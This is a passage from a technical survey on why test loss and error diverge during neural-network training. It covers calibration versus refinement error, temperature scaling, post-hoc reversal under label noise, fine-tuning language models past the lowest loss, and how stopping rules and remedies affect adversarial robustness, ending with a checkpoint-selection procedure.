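Refinement error also depends on more than the error rate. Suppose another network makes 10 mistakes too, but is right on 98% of one half of the images and 82% of the other, and its outputs distinguish the two halves. Its refinement error is 0.28 instead of 0.33, because its outputs show which answers are less reliable.

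### Why the two parts are lowest at different epochs

Late in training, a network's growing confidence is justified on its training images but too high on new ones, so its calibration error on held-out images rises. Its refinement error may still be falling because the network is still learning to distinguish the classes. If so, the total loss, which is the sum of the two errors, is lowest after the calibration error reaches its minimum and before the refinement error does.

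Berta and colleagues show this pattern in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They turned off weight decay for that run to make the effect larger, so the result doesn't indicate how large the effect usually is.

They also analyse a linear classifier on two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ. Let *w* be the classifier's weights and *w\** the best possible ones. The error rate depends only on

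$$a_w=\frac{w^\top\Sigma\,w^*}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}},\qquad \text{error}=\Phi(-a_w/2)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They call $a_w$ the expertise level, and it depends on the direction of *w* but not on its length. The confidence level is $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$, which grows with the length. The probabilities are calibrated when confidence equals expertise, and temperature scaling can always make them equal.

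Suppose that expertise rises from 2 to 2.5 during training, while confidence rises from 2 to 8. The error falls from 15.9% to 10.6%, but the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.44. Temperature scaling would reduce the final loss to 0.25. This is the same separation between the direction and length of the weights that made test loss rise in Soudry and colleagues' theorem.

The calibration error sometimes reaches its minimum after the refinement error. In the same model, Berta and colleagues vary the strength of a penalty on the weights, which has an effect similar to varying the length of training. When most input features are about equally informative, calibration error reaches its minimum before refinement error, as they observe with images. When a few informative features are mixed with many useless ones, the order is usually reversed. In that case, a rule based on refinement would stop training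 earlier than one based on loss.

### The stopping rule and its results

The refinement error is hard to measure exactly, so Berta and colleagues estimate it by the validation loss after temperature scaling. After each epoch, they fit *T* on the validation images and record this loss. They keep the network from the epoch with the lowest loss and apply that epoch's temperature to it. Fitting *T* and measuring the loss on the same images worked about as well as cross-validation, probably because *T* is only one number.

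They tested the rule on an 18-layer ResNet and a wide ResNet, with ten runs of 300 epochs on each of three image datasets. The validation set was 10% of the training images. The table gives the average test loss and test error for three ways of choosing the epoch, always after temperature scaling:

| Network and dataset | Lowest loss | Lowest error | Lowest corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 / 5.4% | 0.155 / 4.9% | 0.154 / 4.9% |
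| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 / 26.8% | 1.001 / 26.9% | 0.983 / 27.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 0.120 / 3.1% | 0.124 / 3.1% | 0.119 / 3.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 / 4.1% | 0.122 / 3.6% | 0.120 / 3.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 / 21.6% | 0.791 / 21.4% | 0.771 / 21.5% |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.109 / 2.7% | 0.112 / 2.7% | 0.109 / 2.7% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the new rule reduced the loss by 2% to 4% compared with stopping at the lowest uncorrected loss. It also reduced the error by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 but barely changed it on the other two datasets. Choosing the epoch by error worked nearly as well on CIFAR-10 but gave a higher loss on the other two.

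Berta and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 196 tabular datasets, using boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. The rule helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on smaller ones were noisy. On average, the uncorrected loss reached its minimum first, followed by the corrected loss and then the error.

One temperature can't remove every calibration error. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that ImageNet images with different logit gaps needed different corrections even when the network's confidence on them was similar. But when they fitted a temperature that depended on the gap, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy began to grow after epoch 30, while the loss kept falling for 80 epochs. A lower corrected loss therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration.

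### Rankings that reverse after correction

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, had already recommended choosing the epoch by its performance after correction rather than before. They studied temperature scaling, weight averaging and ensembling. Weight averaging averages the weights from all epochs so far into one network, and ensembling averages the temperature-scaled logits of several separately trained networks. Unlike temperature scaling, both can change decisions. A "post-hoc reversal" occurs when one network is better than another before such a correction but worse after it.

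Reversals were most common when many labels were wrong. In one experiment, Ranjan and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 images with human labels, about 40% of them incorrect. Between epochs 5 and 50, the ordinary network's error rose while the weight-averaged network's error fell. The best epoch was about 5 for a single network and about 60 for an ensemble of weight-averaged ones. The temperature that gave the lowest loss also rose during training, as expected if the network was becoming more overconfident.

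The next table shows the test error with weight averaging and temperature scaling, depending on whether the researchers chose the epoch before or after applying them:

| Dataset | No correction | Epoch chosen before | Epoch chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 9.75% | 9.09% | 9.10% |
| CIFAR-10, about 17% wrong labels | 28.63% | 27.13% | 24.84% |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% wrong labels | 46.84% | 46.12% | 44.14% |
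| Satellite images, 62 kinds of land use | 43.20% | 42.69% | 39.92% |

With clean labels, the order made no difference. With noisy labels, choosing the epoch too early wasted much of the possible improvement.

Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to how networks learn wrong labels. From one epoch to the next, a network changed its prediction about twice as often on mislabelled training images as on correctly labelled ones. Averaging the weights cancels many of these changes and keeps what the network learned from the correct labels. In their experiments, the weight-averaged network fitted more of the correctly labelled images and fewer of the mislabelled ones.

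If memorizing wrong labels creates small regions of wrong decisions that an attacker can reach, weight averaging might reduce vulnerability by removing some of them, whereas temperature scaling leaves all of them in place. This is only an inference, because Ranjan and colleagues compared loss and error, not robustness.

### Fine-tuning language models past the lowest loss

Developers of language models have trained past the lowest validation loss since at least 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers for InstructGPT. The validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but OpenAI trained for 16 because more epochs improved human ratings. They also improved the scores of a reward model, a network trained to predict those ratings, and OpenAI used these scores to choose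 the final version.

Recent language models can also hold steady or improve at their tasks while the loss rises. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples for each of four tasks. Validation loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch and then rose until the eighth, by 40–120% on the harder tasks. Scores from an automated judge held steady or improved over the same period. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 50 epochs to carry out simulated household tasks. The success rate could keep rising long after the loss had reached its minimum, even on harder tasks than those in training, but it dropped sharply at some late checkpoints.

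Part of the explanation is the same as for image classifiers. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) points out that a multiple-choice test compares the losses of the possible answers. If the loss on the right answer rises from 2.0 to 2.5 and the loss on the best wrong answer rises from 2.5 to 3.5, the model has become better at choosing between them. This result comes from pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model with 64 passes over the same text.

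Validation loss is also harder to interpret for generated text. It measures the probability that the model assigns, word by word, to one reference answer, but a different answer may be just as good. A rising loss can therefore mean that the model assigns more probability to other wording. *Switchcraft* (2026) avoids this complication because it fine-tunes a small language model, DistilBERT, as a classifier that helps send requests to suitable models. Across 20 runs, the validation loss was lowest at epochs 4–5, while a combined measure of precision and recall kept improving slightly until it levelled off at epochs 7–12.

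Ranjan and colleagues also saw reversals when they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on chat examples. A single model's loss got worse between the first and second epochs, but the loss after weight averaging and temperature scaling improved.

These comparisons measure loss and answer quality, so they support only the part of gradient overfitting that concerns loss and error. To test the part about adversarial vulnerability, researchers would need to attack successive checkpoints with altered prompts and count how often the task fails. Raina and colleagues' results on text classifiers suggest that the attack should also correct for logit scale.

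### Why a better stopping rule may choose a less robust network

None of these rules uses attacked images. The corrected loss and the test error measure the network's outputs on the original images, but vulnerability depends on how close those images are to a decision boundary. Two networks can give identical probabilities on every validation image, and so have the same refinement error, even if it takes a perturbation ten times larger to change one network's decisions than the other's.

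Within a single network, the logits do carry some information about this distance. On CIFAR-10, Guo, Tao and colleagues found that the gap between the two largest logits had a correlation of 0.68 with the smallest perturbation a Carlini–Wagner attack needed. But as in Seguin and colleagues' experiments, a gap that ranks images within one network can't be used to rank epochs.

With images, choosing by corrected loss tends to select a later epoch than choosing by uncorrected loss. In the 2019 training curves, adversarial error was rising during those later epochs, so the corrected loss would probably have led to a version of that network that was more accurate but easier to fool. In a network with delayed robustness, like those that Humayun and colleagues reported, a later epoch could instead be safer. Test error and corrected loss aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

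### What each remedy changes

Only some remedies for rising test loss change the network's decisions. The table gives each remedy's usual effects compared with ordinary cross-entropy training to the last epoch.

| Remedy | Test loss | Test error | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Lower if the network is overconfident | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Stopping at the lowest test loss | Lower | Often slightly higher | Lower in the 2019 experiment |
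| Weight decay | Lower if it limits overconfidence | Lower at a suitable strength, higher if too strong | Lower in some small networks |
| Label smoothing | Lower if confident mistakes dominate | Lower or higher | Not determined by confidence |
| Squared loss | Comparable only after rescaling | Lower or higher | Not determined by confidence |
| Input-gradient penalty | Lower or higher | Higher in the 2019 experiments | Lower |
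| Adversarial training | Lower or higher | Usually higher | Lower for attacks like those used in training |

Early stopping and temperature scaling can lower the loss by a similar amount, but only early stopping changes the network's decisions. That change can make the network less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but it can also make it less accurate. In the experiments by Berta and colleagues, stopping at the lowest loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a percentage point.

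Weight decay limits the logits during training, which is different from shrinking them afterwards. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, point out that in a ReLU network without biases or batch normalization, smaller weights act like a higher temperature. While the logits stay small, correctly classified images still contribute to the loss and help determine the decision boundary.

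They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. In earlier work, an attack that changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range caused 99% error. The same attack caused 64% error with strong ℓ2 weight decay and 43% with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. The ordinary error rose from 1.6% to about 4%. They used the fast gradient sign method, which is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier, so the improvement can't come from a weak attack. The size of the weights alone doesn't affect a linear classifier's decisions, so weight decay must have changed the direction of the boundary.

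The evidence for deeper networks is less clear. Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. For perturbations below 16/255, weight decay usually raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by 3–6 percentage points. For larger perturbations, the network without weight decay was more accurate, but its accuracy had fallen to about 15%. Both networks also used label smoothing and, judging by the written procedure, PGD training after epoch 50, so the comparison measures the effect of adding weight decay to other remedies. In Rice and colleagues' 18-layer ResNet, weight decay barely improved the best adversarial error and didn't prevent the late rise.

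Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label with a softer target. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the correct class gets a target probability of 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. The logit difference that minimizes the training loss is then log 91, or about 4.5, instead of infinity. If a network reaches exactly these probabilities on test images but picks the wrong class for 5% of them, its average test loss is 0.32. With a logit difference of 15 and the same mistakes, the loss would be 0.75.

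Squared loss also has a finite target. It sums the squared differences between the logits and the one-hot label, so the best logits are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These logits are too small for the softmax to give confident probabilities. A ten-class network that produced them with 95% accuracy would have a cross-entropy of 1.51, and dividing its logits by a temperature of about 0.19 would reduce this to 0.31. Anyone comparing the test loss of such a network with that of one trained with cross-entropy should therefore apply temperature scaling to both.

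Label smoothing and squared loss can stop the logits from growing without making the network robust, because neither limits how quickly the logits change with the pixels. Soft targets did reduce the loss of robustness late in training in one of Li and Spratling's comparisons, but those targets came from two other networks, and the training was adversarial.

A penalty on the input gradient addresses sensitivity to the pixels more directly, and in 2019 it made networks less vulnerable but somewhat less accurate. But large logits also shrink this gradient on correctly classified images, so a network could partly reduce the penalty without moving its decision boundaries. Testing the network with an attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient might then overestimate its robustness.

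Adversarial training changes how the network classifies images close to the training images, and it has the strongest evidence of reducing vulnerability. The resulting networks usually have smaller logits but make more mistakes on original images, so the test loss could be higher or lower. The protection can be specific to the attack used in training. Galloway and colleagues trained the linear classifier of 3s and 7s on perturbations that changed every pixel slightly, and it classified 71% of images correctly under that attack. Its accuracy fell to chance when they set a small number of well-chosen pixels to full brightness. A classifier without adversarial training resisted this second attack better.

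Weak attacks have made several remedies look better than they were. Galloway and colleagues criticize two earlier defences that their developers had tested with single-step attacks. Such an attack follows a straight-line approximation of the loss, so a network with a more curved loss can defeat it even if there are still adversarial examples nearby that a multi-step attack can find. The same caution applies to the "super-fitted" networks that resisted only cross-entropy attacks, and to the text classifiers that lost their apparent robustness when the attacker rescaled the logits.

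### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

A researcher who needs both accuracy and robustness can train the network once and decide afterwards which epoch to keep:

1. Save a checkpoint every few epochs, and continue well past the lowest validation loss.
2. For each checkpoint, record the validation error and the validation loss before and after temperature scaling.
3. Attack the same validation images at every checkpoint, using a loss that doesn't vanish when the network is confident. Choose a limit at which some attacks fail and others succeed, or measure the smallest perturbation that changes each decision.
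4. Run a stronger combination, such as AutoAttack, on the few best candidates.
5. Choose one checkpoint according to what the network is for, and measure its final performance on separate test images.

With 1,000 attacked images and an adversarial error of about 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise. Attacking the same images at every checkpoint makes the comparison more precise.

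Suppose the measurements for three checkpoints are as follows:

| Epoch | Validation error | Loss | Loss after temperature scaling | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.0% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 31% |
| 90 | 6.7% | 0.31 | 0.22 | 37% |
| 200 | 6.4% | 0.45 | 0.23 | 46% |

If the user needs only the predicted class and expects no attacks, epoch 200 is the best choice. If the probabilities matter, as in a car that uses them to determine how much to rely on its camera, epoch 90 with temperature scaling is better. If attacks are likely, epoch 40 has an adversarial error 15 percentage points lower than epoch 200, though its ordinary error is 1.6 points higher. If an adversarial error of 31% is still too high, the researcher would have to change the training method, for example by adding adversarial training, and compare checkpoints again.
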